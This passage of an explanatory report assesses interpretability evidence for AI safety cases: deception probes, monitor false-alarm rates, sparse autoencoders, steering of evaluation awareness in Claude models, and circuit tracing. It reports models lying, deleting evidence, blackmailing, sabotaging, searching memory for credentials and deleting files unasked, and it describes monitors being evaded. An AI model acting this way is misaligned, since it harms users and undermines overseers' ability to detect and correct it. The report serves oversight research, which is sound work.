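
−*y* log *p* − (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)

This penalty is close to zero when the probe is confident and right, and grows without limit as it becomes confident and wrong.

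To turn a probability into an alarm, the researchers pick a threshold using transcripts they did not train on. The choice depends partly on how bad each kind of mistake is. Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Compared with a missed attack, they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times as bad and a false alarm on a harmless question about security as less than half as bad.

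Finally, they test the probe on a third set of transcripts. *Recall* is the share of bad transcripts that set off the alarm, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless ones that do. Papers often report AUROC instead, which is the chance that a randomly chosen bad transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. It equals the area under a curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate, so it covers every threshold, including many that nobody would use. False-alarm rates below 1% contribute at most 0.01 to that area, so a probe that caught nothing at those rates could still have an AUROC of 0.99.

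This happens in practice, if less starkly. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents under pressure, reports a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the bad runs when its threshold was set to give false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% when it was set for 1%. The agent in these runs was a Gemini model, but the activations came from a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the transcripts. The result therefore shows that the transcripts contain signs of falsification that GLM's activations reflect, but it shows nothing about what was going on inside Gemini.

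Even when the activations come from the right model, a successful probe shows only that they contain information about the property. The model may not use that information, or may not use the probe's direction. Suppose one activation equals *c* + *e*, where *c* tracks deception and *e* is unrelated noise, and a second activation equals *e* alone. The best probe recovers *c* exactly by subtracting the second activation from the first, so it gives them equal and opposite weights even though the second has nothing to do with deception. Steering along the probe's direction would change both activations, and we can't tell from the probe's accuracy whether the rest of the model ever performs the subtraction.

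### Probes for deception

In one of the best-known tests of probes for strategic deception, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on a model's activations on contrasting pairs of prompts. They reported catching at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the published code that set the threshold. Correcting it lowered recall to 73.2%. Changing the threshold does not affect AUROC, so anyone who looked only at AUROC would have missed the discrepancy.

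Cooney and colleagues tested four lie detectors, two of them probes, on 31 models they had prompted to lie about trivia questions. All four tended to do better on more capable models. But the probes did much worse on models the team had trained to lie, and one did roughly no better than guessing. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, though they may still be useful alongside other auditing methods.

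The strongest results so far come from *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues at FAR.AI, 2026). The researchers trained probes on about 153,000 transcripts, labelled by whether the model says something it has reason to believe is false, and then tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary tasks. In some runs, the agent also had instructions to complete a second task that the user had not asked for. After each action, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" They supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn and compared the probe's scores for each answer.

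On the SHADE-Arena tests, the probes' best AUROC was 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best monitor that read only the agent's actions. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. These gaps are small, but AUROC can understate a difference as easily as it can overstate a probe's performance. For one agent, at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the bad steps than a text monitor did.

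This is good evidence that probes can compete with text monitors, but weaker evidence about what would happen at RobotCorp. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the threshold on the same steps they used to measure recall, which a developer can't do in advance. The 1% false alarm rate is also per step, so if an honest agent takes fifty steps and false alarms are independent, about 40% of its runs will set off at least one. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. The text monitors could not see the agents' written reasoning, and some of the most capable commercial models did poorly as monitors because their providers blocked many requests.

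### The difficulty of finding real examples

All these figures depend on correctly labelled transcripts. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can label confidently for strategic deception, in which a model tries to create a false belief in order to achieve something.

Deceptive behaviour can be a reflex. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play has misled its owner, but it may just have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it stops when the owner is obviously sceptical, that is some evidence that it takes the owner's beliefs into account. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may not be trying to make Alice believe anything.

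The model may also be role-playing rather than trying to deceive. In one widely used test, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro lied, but it also described its own ramrod posture and unflinching gaze, as if it were writing a story. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used a scenario open to the same doubt, in which a model playing a trading bot makes an illegal trade and can then lie to its boss about it.

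A prompt can also change what a model believes. When Smith, Chughtai and Nanda told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think it is more accurate to say that the prompt changed Gemini's belief about itself than that Gemini was lying.

Wrong labels can make a reported error rate very misleading. Suppose a probe catches 95% of the transcripts labelled "deceptive" in a test, but nine in ten of the transcripts with that label are role-play. The probe might catch all of the role-play and only half of the strategic deception, since 0.9 × 100% + 0.1 × 50% = 95%. A bigger test set of the same kind wouldn't reveal this.

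Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid part of the problem by choosing a narrower target. Most of their labels depend on a contradiction within the transcript, as when a tool reports one thing and the model then tells the user another. They estimate that under 1% of their labels are wrong by this definition. But the definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and it leaves out statements that are misleading but true. A safety case that relies on these probes should claim that they detect known falsehoods, not scheming.

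Researchers could instead take their labels from the model's written reasoning, where it sometimes states a plan to deceive. But this would label all unstated deception as honest, so the test could not show whether a detector finds deception in general or only deception the model has put into words. Cooney and colleagues point out that the problem is partly circular. To certify an example as a lie, a researcher must show that the model believes something other than what it says, which is already a form of lie detection. The certified examples will therefore be lies that at least one existing method can find.

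### Sparse autoencoders against simple probes

A probe's score comes without an explanation, so many researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would lead to better classifiers. If the entries in an autoencoder's dictionary correspond to the model's real concepts, a classifier built from a few of them should depend on the right concepts rather than on accidental patterns in the training data. It should then be more accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

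Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, tested this in 2025 on harmful requests to Gemma 2 9B, a small open model. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, some disguised in ways absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. Classifiers built from a single entry in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary could not fit the training data well. Those built from around twenty entries could, but they did distinctly worse than the probe on the new prompts. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

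Kantamneni and colleagues found much the same on 113 datasets, which matters because one task could be a poor test of a general method. They added probes based on sparse autoencoders to a set of five standard kinds, and chose the best probe for each task on separate data. Adding the autoencoder probes made average performance slightly worse, and gave no consistent advantage when examples were few, classes were unbalanced, labels were noisy or the inputs shifted. Rahman later got a similar result in *Do SAE Features Actually Help Detect Jailbreaks?*, which compared detection methods on four models. Autoencoder features did worse than linear probes on all four.

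One likely reason is that an autoencoder learns to reconstruct the activations as a whole, so it can discard a detail that matters little to the total but a lot to one property. When Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained a linear probe on the reconstructed activations instead of the originals, it did slightly worse on the new prompts. The autoencoder's dictionary may also lack the right concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data with known features, and their autoencoders recovered only 9% of those features.

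Sam Marks, replying online to the DeepMind results, argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce classifiers that generalise better, so the experiments test a theory about classifiers more than they test autoencoders. He also thinks that a probe used only to classify shouldn't count as interpretability. A monitoring claim doesn't depend on who is right, because it needs a low error rate, and simple probes have achieved error rates at least as low as those of the more interpretable alternative.

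Autoencoders did help reveal a flaw in the data. The DeepMind team noticed that one of the entries that best separated harmful from harmless prompts was active on question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. A probe could have learned to treat a missing question mark as a sign of harm and still done well on test data from the same sources. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simpler methods could also reveal this kind of flaw.

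### A probe for Gemini

Google DeepMind has since put probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This task escapes much of the labelling problem, because a security expert can read a prompt and judge what it asks for. But Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts could fail badly on long ones. Their tests on Gemini 2.5 Flash included the following results:

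| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 14.2% | 13.6% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 0.7% |

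The formula for the averaging probe explains the 99.1%. An attack that takes up 1,000 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt contributes about a thousandth of the average, so the harmless code around it determines the score. Taking the highest running average solves this problem but makes false alarms more likely on long harmless prompts, which have many more chances to produce one high score. The selected probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest, which avoids the worst of both problems. But it still missed more than two in five of the attacks that another model had rewritten as stories, and Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do not much reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

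RobotCorp would face the same problem if it tested its monitor on short pieces of code and then used it on an agent that works for hours. The probe's measured error rate on the short pieces could be accurate and still be almost useless for predicting its error rate in the long sessions.

### When nearly every alarm is false

Suppose a monitor checks 1,000,000 transcripts, of which 100 are bad. It catches 95% of the bad ones and has a 1% false-alarm rate. It then raises 95 true alarms, and also 9,999 false ones, which is 1% of the 999,900 harmless transcripts. Of 10,094 alarms in total, fewer than 1% are real. In general, if π is the share of transcripts that are bad, *r* is recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

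*r*π / (*r*π + *f*(1 − π))

The monitor is still informative, because an alarm multiplies the odds that a transcript is bad by *r*/*f*, which is 95. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so they only reach 95 to 9,999. For half of the alarms to be real, with recall unchanged, the false-alarm rate would have to be below one in 10,000. Few published tests measure recall at false-alarm rates that low, and the results from *AgentDecept* show how quickly recall can fall as the threshold gets stricter.

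RobotCorp's claim that its monitor flags 95% of planted flaws and 1% of honest changes could therefore be true even if the monitor protects nobody. At five minutes each, 10,094 alarms would take about 840 hours to review, and reviewers who find that 99% are false may stop reading carefully. RobotCorp could block every flagged change automatically, but it would then lose 1% of its honest work. The safety case needs a claim about what happens after an alarm, with evidence that the people or systems responsible can handle the number of alarms.

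A second stage of review can help a great deal. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and wrongly confirms 1% of the false ones, about 86 true and 100 false alarms remain, so nearly half are real. But the harmless transcripts that reach the second stage already looked suspicious to the first, so the second may wrongly confirm more of them. If it confirms 10%, about 1,000 false alarms remain and only 8% of the remaining alarms are real. The assessor needs the second stage's error rate on transcripts that the first stage flagged, not on transcripts in general.

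A second stage can't recover the five bad transcripts the first one missed, and in this example it misses about ten more, so overall recall falls from 95% to about 86%. Developers can compensate by making the first stage more sensitive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Anthropic built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to stop people getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the model's activations as it writes and passes suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, and the final decision combines the two scores. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the whole system flagged 0.05%. Out of a million exchanges, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and 500 would be flagged. If 100 of the million were harmful, at most a fifth of those flags could be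 correct, which is far better than 1%.

Flag rates alone don't show how much a system misses. Cunningham and colleagues also had people attack their system, and in about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, the attackers found one serious vulnerability. In an earlier experiment, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. This is some evidence that a probe and a text classifier make different mistakes.

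### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor who receives a probe result as evidence for a monitoring claim should ask for five things.

- Test data that resemble deployment in length, number of turns and subject, and that include the attempts at evasion the claim covers. Training data can be more artificial. Those of Hollinsworth and colleagues largely were, and their probes still worked on long agent runs.
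- Recall at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance, with the threshold set on separate data and the rate given per transcript if people will review transcripts. The number of examples matters too. If a monitor catches 95 of 100 bad transcripts, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. Showing that false alarms are rarer than one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 harmless transcripts without a single alarm.
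- A comparison, on the same data, with a monitor that reads only text, and with simply asking the model. In one of Hollinsworth and colleagues' tests, a model's own tendency to answer yes or no when asked about its earlier answer was nearly as informative as the best probe on most of the larger models. If text does as well, the safety claim may not need an interpretability result, although a probe may still be worth having because it is much cheaper to run.
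- A new test after every update to the model. A probe's **w** is a direction in one model's activations, and further training can change what lies along it. Results also vary between models. On SHADE-Arena, Hollinsworth and colleagues' four kinds of probe performed about equally well on most large models, but on one, Kimi K3, the simplest had an AUROC of 0.89 and the best two had 0.98.
- A record of whether training put pressure on the signal. If a developer rewards a model for a low deception score, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to deceive in ways the probe doesn't detect. Choosing between versions of a model by their scores creates a weaker pressure of the same kind. Cooney and colleagues did not test their detectors on models trained to evade them, and regard this as an important next step. Until someone has done so for the probe in question, an error rate measured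 before such training is not evidence about the model that comes out of it.

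## Judging a result that changes behaviour

A probe can accurately read information that the model doesn't use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. RobotCorp would need such an experiment to claim that evaluation awareness had not distorted its agent's test results. Anthropic has run similar experiments on several Claude models and published the results in system cards, the documents that accompany its releases.

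### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablating a direction **v** sets **v**·**h** to zero, but zero may be an unusual value. If **v**·**h** is normally around 5, setting it to zero disturbs the model in a way that ordinary text never would, so researchers often set it to its average instead.

Activation patching copies a value from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and gives "John" when the names are the other way round. A researcher runs both prompts, takes one component's activations from the second run and inserts them into the first. If the model now answers "John", that component carried information that settles the name. To patch a single direction from run B into run A, the researcher replaces **h**ᴬ with

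**h**ᴬ + (**v**·**h**ᴮ − **v**·**h**ᴬ)**v**

Researchers use interchange interventions to test whether an internal state plays the role of a variable in a higher-level account.

Steering adds a fixed amount instead, which researchers often scale to the size of the activations:

**h** → **h** + α*N***v**

Here *N* is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer and α is the strength. A negative α inhibits the direction. Researchers often compute **v** from contrasting prompts, for example by subtracting the activations on "The following is a real scenario" from those on "The following is a fictional scenario".

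Inhibiting a direction differs from ablating it because steering subtracts the same amount whether or not the state is present. If **v**·**h** is 2 and the researcher subtracts 10, the result is −8. For a direction that separates tests from conversations, this may amount to a strong impression of being in a real conversation, not just the absence of suspicion.

### Necessary, sufficient and normal causes

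Under given conditions, a state is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if adding it produces the behaviour. *How to Use and Interpret Activation Patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses logic gates to show that a state can be one without being the other. For example, a payment agent might have one state that represents a large amount and another that represents an unknown recipient. If the agent blocks a payment only when both states are present, removing either lets the payment through, so both are necessary, but adding just one to an ordinary payment has no effect. If the agent blocks a payment when either state is present, adding either is sufficient, but removing one has no effect when the other is also present. Researchers who only remove states, or only add them, can therefore miss causes that the other test would find.

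Neither test shows what normally causes the behaviour. Water in the fuel tank will stop a car, but most breakdowns have other causes. To claim that a state normally causes a behaviour, researchers also need to show that when the behaviour occurs without intervention, the state is present and strong enough to cause it.

### Steering evaluation awareness in Claude

The first of these experiments on evaluation awareness appears in Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*. The researchers gave the model 100 invented scenarios in which it could do something unethical. In more than 80% of them, the model said it seemed to be in a test, and it misbehaved in none.

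They then chose 14 directions that they had some reason to associate with evaluation awareness. Ten came from a sparse autoencoder and had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "living in a simulation or dream". The other four came from contrasting prompts, such as one that described the assistant as being tested and one that described it as having a conversation. The researchers inhibited each direction at every token.

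Inhibiting any of the chosen features made the model mention tests less often. Inhibiting some of them also made it misbehave, usually in 5% or fewer of the scenarios and in at most 8–9%. As a control, the researchers inhibited ten random autoencoder features at the same strength. The model again mentioned tests somewhat less often, but it never misbehaved. So some of the drop in mentions comes from disturbing the model at all, while the misbehaviour seems to depend on which features are inhibited.

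In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 plays an assistant that has been leaking a company's techniques to students and has a chance to delete the evidence without leaving a log. It normally refuses, and in the published example it did so without mentioning a test. When the researchers inhibited the direction that represents testing as opposed to conversation, the model did its routine work and then deleted the files. This suggests that it had refused partly because it recognised the test without saying so. But the steered model deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual when Claude misbehaves without steering, and Anthropic accepts that steering may have damaged the model's reasoning.

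The effect also varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, inhibition raised misbehaviour from zero to a few per cent. In a test about financial crimes, misbehaviour stayed at zero throughout.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a better control. In the Sonnet experiment, the random features matched the autoencoder directions in strength, but the directions from contrasting prompts varied in strength and had no matched control. For Opus 4.6, the researchers made the control directions the same way as the real ones, but from irrelevant pairs of sentences such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station". Anthropic used the same kind of control on an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. Both experiments relied mainly on automated audits, in which another AI model sets up scenarios and scores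 Claude's behaviour.

| Model | Directions inhibited | Random controls | Change in misbehaviour | Compared with unsteered models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | Ten autoencoder features, four contrasts | Ten autoencoder features | From 0% to at most 8–9% in invented scenarios | Below Sonnet 4, at about 11% |
| Opus 4.6 | Four contrasts | Irrelevant contrasts | Moderate increase in audits for one direction; near zero throughout in three tests of sabotage, framing and blackmail | Above Opus 4.5, below Sonnet 4.5 |
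| Mythos Preview, early version | Three contrasts | Irrelevant contrasts | Moderate increase in audits, mostly in cooperation with misuse | Below Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 |

A direction might mix recognition of tests with ethics, so inhibiting it could weaken both. For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic thought this unlikely because the contrasting prompts did not mention good or bad conduct. That argument is weaker for Mythos Preview, where one of the three directions came from prompts about agents that behave differently when watched.

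### What the experiments establish

These experiments suggest that Claude's good behaviour in some test scenarios depends partly on directions associated with recognising tests, but they don't show how the model would behave in real use. For Opus 4.6, the largest increase was in cooperation with harmful requests, and Anthropic points out that the model may detect misuse partly by suspecting a test. If so, a real criminal's request would arouse the same suspicion, and the steered model would behave worse than the one customers use.

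The experiments also don't rule out other hidden misbehaviour. Suppose steering removes recognition in a share *q* of runs and leaves the others unchanged, with no misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves in a share *m* of the runs without recognition, the researchers will observe misbehaviour in *qm* of all runs. An observed rate of 8% means that *m* is 8% if steering always works, but 32% if it works a quarter of the time. If steering never works, the researchers will see no misbehaviour however badly the model would behave without recognition, so a result of zero is reassuring only if somebody has measured *q*.

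Anthropic tried to check this on Opus 4.6 with an activation oracle, a version of a model trained to answer questions about activations. The researchers applied it to 50 random tokens from each transcript of a blackmail scenario. Steering almost eliminated spoken awareness of the test, but unspoken awareness still appeared fairly common. This may be an overestimate, because the researchers counted a transcript if the oracle's answer on any of the 50 tokens suggested awareness. An oracle that was wrong on 2% of tokens would flag about 64% of transcripts that contained no awareness.

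Nobody yet has a reliable way to detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B to print the symbol § in its answer when it recognises a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the symbol from earlier activations using ten probes, activation oracles, and a method that converts activations into likely words. None of these worked reliably. One probe used a direction built from Hua and colleagues' contrasting prompts, which were also the source of two of the four directions for Opus 4.6. That direction was the most effective one they found for steering. It seems that a direction can effectively steer a model towards acting as if tested, or as if deployed, without reliably showing whether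 the model has recognised a test.

A developer can at least try the method on a model whose response to tests is known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to add type hints, which are optional labels in Python code, when it believed it was being evaluated. The model treated any contact with a fictional evaluation company as a sign of a test. Steering it to act as if it were deployed reduced the type hints. The researchers had derived the steering direction from the model before this training, so they did not need to know how its behaviour in tests would later change. This is good evidence that steering can work when training has installed the response and the cue is explicit. RobotCorp's agent would have to rely on subtler cues, such as a suspiciously convenient opportunity to plant a flaw, and steering might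 not work as well with those.

Newer models have the same problem. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5, from June 2026, shows significant awareness of being evaluated, which it doesn't always put into words, although Anthropic has seen only modest effects on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 5. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview treats the company's limited work on model internals as further reassurance. However, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, called for deeper investigation of evaluation awareness when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

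### From possible causes to normal ones

For Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic also tested whether the features predicted the model's behaviour without steering. The researchers sampled an earlier version of the model ten times on each of the 100 scenarios, because the final version mentioned tests too often for a useful comparison. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four features distinguished good behaviour from bad only slightly better than chance. These features can influence the model's behaviour, but they explain little of why it behaves well in some responses and badly in others.

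A factor can be important even if it doesn't explain why cases differ. Oxygen is a cause of every house fire, but it doesn't explain why one house burned and its neighbour didn't, because both had oxygen. Similarly, if the model recognises nearly every scenario as a test, that recognition could account for much of its good behaviour and still predict almost nothing about the differences between runs.

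*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, connects the two kinds of evidence more closely. The researchers had the model write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions. They averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions, and removed patterns also common in neutral text. They do not claim that the resulting directions show the model feels anything.

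They then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people, and gave each activity an Elo score, the rating system used in chess. Activities tended to score higher when the "blissful" direction was more active on them (a correlation of 0.71) and lower when "hostile" was more active (−0.74). To test whether the directions affected the choices, the researchers steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone as a control. Adding "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with an even chance of being chosen would rise to about 77% with "blissful" and fall to about 15% with "hostile".

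The most persuasive result is that, across 35 emotions, the better an emotion's natural activity predicted the model's preferences, the more steering with it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85. If steering merely disrupted the model, we would not expect its effects to follow the pattern in unsteered activations so closely. But the steering was strong, at half the average length of the activations, and the experiment measured stated preferences between two options. Sofroniew and colleagues report that the emotion directions also affect blackmail, sycophancy and reward hacking (gaming the way a task is scored).

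Anthropic studied destructive actions by an earlier version of Mythos Preview in a similar way. These included deleting files that the user had not asked it to delete. The researchers cut off real coding transcripts just before the destructive step and let the model continue. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take destructive actions more often, while steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In unsteered transcripts, positive emotions were on average more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses to think. The agreement between the two experiments makes this surprising finding easier to believe. An investigator at RobotCorp should look for the same agreement before blaming an incident on an internal state, and should then test that state in the recorded run.

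### Features that look the same

Researchers usually name a feature after the texts on which it is most active and the words it makes more likely. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) shows that such names can fail to predict a feature's effects. Two features in a Claude model seemed to represent green, and both were active when a prompt asked for the colour of grass. Inhibiting one changed the answer to "Red", while inhibiting the other did nothing.

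The two features had different effects because they connect to different later features. The effective one led to features involved in naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other led to features for the numerical codes that specify colours on web pages. This second feature didn't matter for the original question, but when the researchers asked for the code for green and inhibited it, the answer changed to the code for blue.

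The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates, with a score of 0 if it always put the feature that changed the answer first and an average of 0.5 for random ranking. With only the texts on which each feature was most active, the model scored 0.457, little better than chance. Adding the words each feature promotes brought the score to 0.446, and adding the connections to later features brought it to 0.355. The improvement is modest, and the experiment is small and presented by Anthropic as preliminary.

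The same problem arises with features that matter for safety. Of several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, only one made the model resort to blackmail when the researchers amplified it. Judging by its connections, that feature seemed to concern acting on desperation, whereas the others seemed to concern talking about it. If RobotCorp had tested one of the others, it might have concluded that desperation has no effect on its agent. A safety case should therefore identify the exact direction the researchers changed, since a label such as "desperation" could refer to several directions.

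### How interventions mislead

*Unnatural activations.* A push of a tenth of the average activation length can be unusually large along one direction, because activations have thousands of dimensions. If a vector of length *N* were spread evenly over 10,000 perpendicular directions, its component along each would be *N*/100, so a push of *N*/10 along one of them would be ten times the usual size. The problem is easy to miss because the total length would hardly change. Directions that represent concepts may vary more than this, so researchers should measure the range of **v**·**h** on ordinary text and check whether steering takes it outside that range.

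Researchers should also test a feature at several steering strengths in both directions. In one coding session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed and started searching the computer's memory for them. Anthropic found that inhibiting a feature for unsafe code made the model stick to ordinary methods. Amplifying the feature also reduced the searching, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. In other settings, moderate steering increased bad behaviour and stronger steering reduced it. Someone who tried only one strength could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the feature does.

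Ten random directions are a small control group. A chosen direction that was no different from the random ones would still have the largest effect of the eleven one time in eleven. If researchers tried 14 such directions and reported the best, it would beat all ten random ones more than half the time (14/24). The Sonnet 4.5 result is stronger than this, because several chosen directions caused misbehaviour and no random one did. Assessors should still ask for more random directions, made in the same way and applied at the same strength, and ask researchers to predict which direction will work before they test it.

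*Damage to other abilities.* A model that can no longer think clearly may do harm for that reason alone. Anthropic excluded garbled transcripts of Sonnet 4.5, but this doesn't catch subtler damage. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that steering had no significant effect on two multiple-choice tests of practical biology. Anthropic ran these tests to look for signs that the model had been hiding its knowledge, but the result also shows that steering left this knowledge intact. It is weaker evidence about the ability to reason through a long audit, which developers should test with harmless tasks of similar length under the same steering.

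*Backup pathways.* Removing a component may have little effect because another takes over. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) identified parts of the small model GPT-2 that supply the name in sentences like the one about Mary and John. When they removed these parts, others that had previously contributed little largely took over supplying the name. The original parts had helped cause the output, even though they weren't necessary for it. Researchers can check for backups by removing likely ones at the same time, and by measuring a component's immediate effect before later layers can compensate. Inhibiting several directions for evaluation awareness together would better test whether the model can still recognise an evaluation than inhibiting each one separately.

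*The subspace illusion.* Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that patching a direction can change behaviour even though the model doesn't normally use that direction. Suppose one activation is 1 when the right answer is "Mary" and 0 when it is "John", but later layers ignore it. A second activation is always 0, but later layers would respond if it changed. Now take the direction halfway between them, **v** = (1, 1)/√2, and patch it from a "Mary" run, (1, 0), into a "John" run, (0, 0). The formula for patching gives

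(0, 0) + (1/√2)**v** = (½, ½)

The second activation now has a value it never normally takes, and the model may answer "Mary". This makes the direction appear to carry the name, but only the first activation carries it, and that activation doesn't affect the answer. The second can affect the answer but normally carries no information. Patching the two activations separately reveals the illusion because neither patch changes the answer. Later layers ignore the first activation, and the second is 0 in both runs.

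In a reply the following year, Wu, Geiger and colleagues argued that good explanations could also count as illusions under this definition, and that the real examples resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and tested their directions. The dispute is partly about what should count as an explanation, but on either view it is worth doing the separate patches and testing on new prompts. The risk is greatest when researchers search for the direction that changes behaviour most, because that search may well find a combination like this one. Anthropic's directions for evaluation awareness came from contrasting prompts and from autoencoders, so the risk is lower for them.

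## Judging a mechanistic explanation

Steering tests one internal state at a time. To claim that RobotCorp's agent will behave well on inputs unlike those it was tested on, a developer also needs to know how the agent's internal states work together and how much else could affect its behavior. Circuit tracing, the method used to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers, is the best-developed way to find this out in a commercial language model.

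### How circuit tracing works

When Haiku reads "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", it continues with "Austin". It might work out the state first, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities. Lindsey and colleagues traced the computation to find out which.

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes the information at each token. The researchers first train another network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the MLPs. It takes each MLP's input, represents it with a few active features from a large dictionary (30 million features for Haiku), and reconstructs the MLP's output from the features of that layer and earlier ones. Substituting these reconstructions for the MLPs' outputs gives a *replacement model*. A transcoder's features can serve as parts of a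 mechanism because the transcoder imitates a step of the computation, whereas a sparse autoencoder only re-expresses the activations at one point.

The imitation is imperfect. If **m** is an MLP's real output on some token, then

**m** = Σ *a*ᵢ**f**ᵢ + **e**

where the sum is the reconstruction and **e** is an *error term* for whatever the features miss. To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the error terms back in and fix the attention patterns at their values in the original model. The replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This agreement is no evidence for the explanation, because it would hold however bad the dictionary was. If the features captured nothing, **e** would simply equal **m**.

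Next, the researchers draw an *attribution graph*. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely next tokens. Once the attention patterns and errors are fixed, contributions to a feature add up, so the edge from a feature *s* to a feature *t* has a definite strength, *a*ₛ*w*ₛₜ, where *a*ₛ is how active *s* is and *w*ₛₜ depends on the model's weights and the fixed attention patterns. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features for saying the name of a capital. Both groups activate features for saying "Austin". A direct edge also connects "Dallas" to "say Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route through Texas and a memorised shortcut.

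A full graph is too big to read, so the researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that they can typically remove nine in ten nodes and lose only about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand and label each group, for example "Texas".

Finally, the researchers intervene on the original model. This step is essential because the replacement model could reach "Austin" by a route the original doesn't use. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California features from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento". The graph predicted this result, and a model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced it.

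### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that circuit tracing works well on about a quarter of prompts, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Those prompts may also be unusually simple, so we can't treat them as a random sample of what the model does.

The size of the remainder depends on how one measures it. Without the error terms, the largest replacement that Ameisen and colleagues built for an 18-layer model picked the same next token as the original only about half the time. They also measure what share of each node's input comes from features or tokens rather than errors, and what share of the influence on the output traces back to the prompt. The second share is usually lower because errors accumulate along a path. If 80% of each node's input comes from features or tokens, only about 51% of the influence traces back to the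 prompt after three steps (0.8³).

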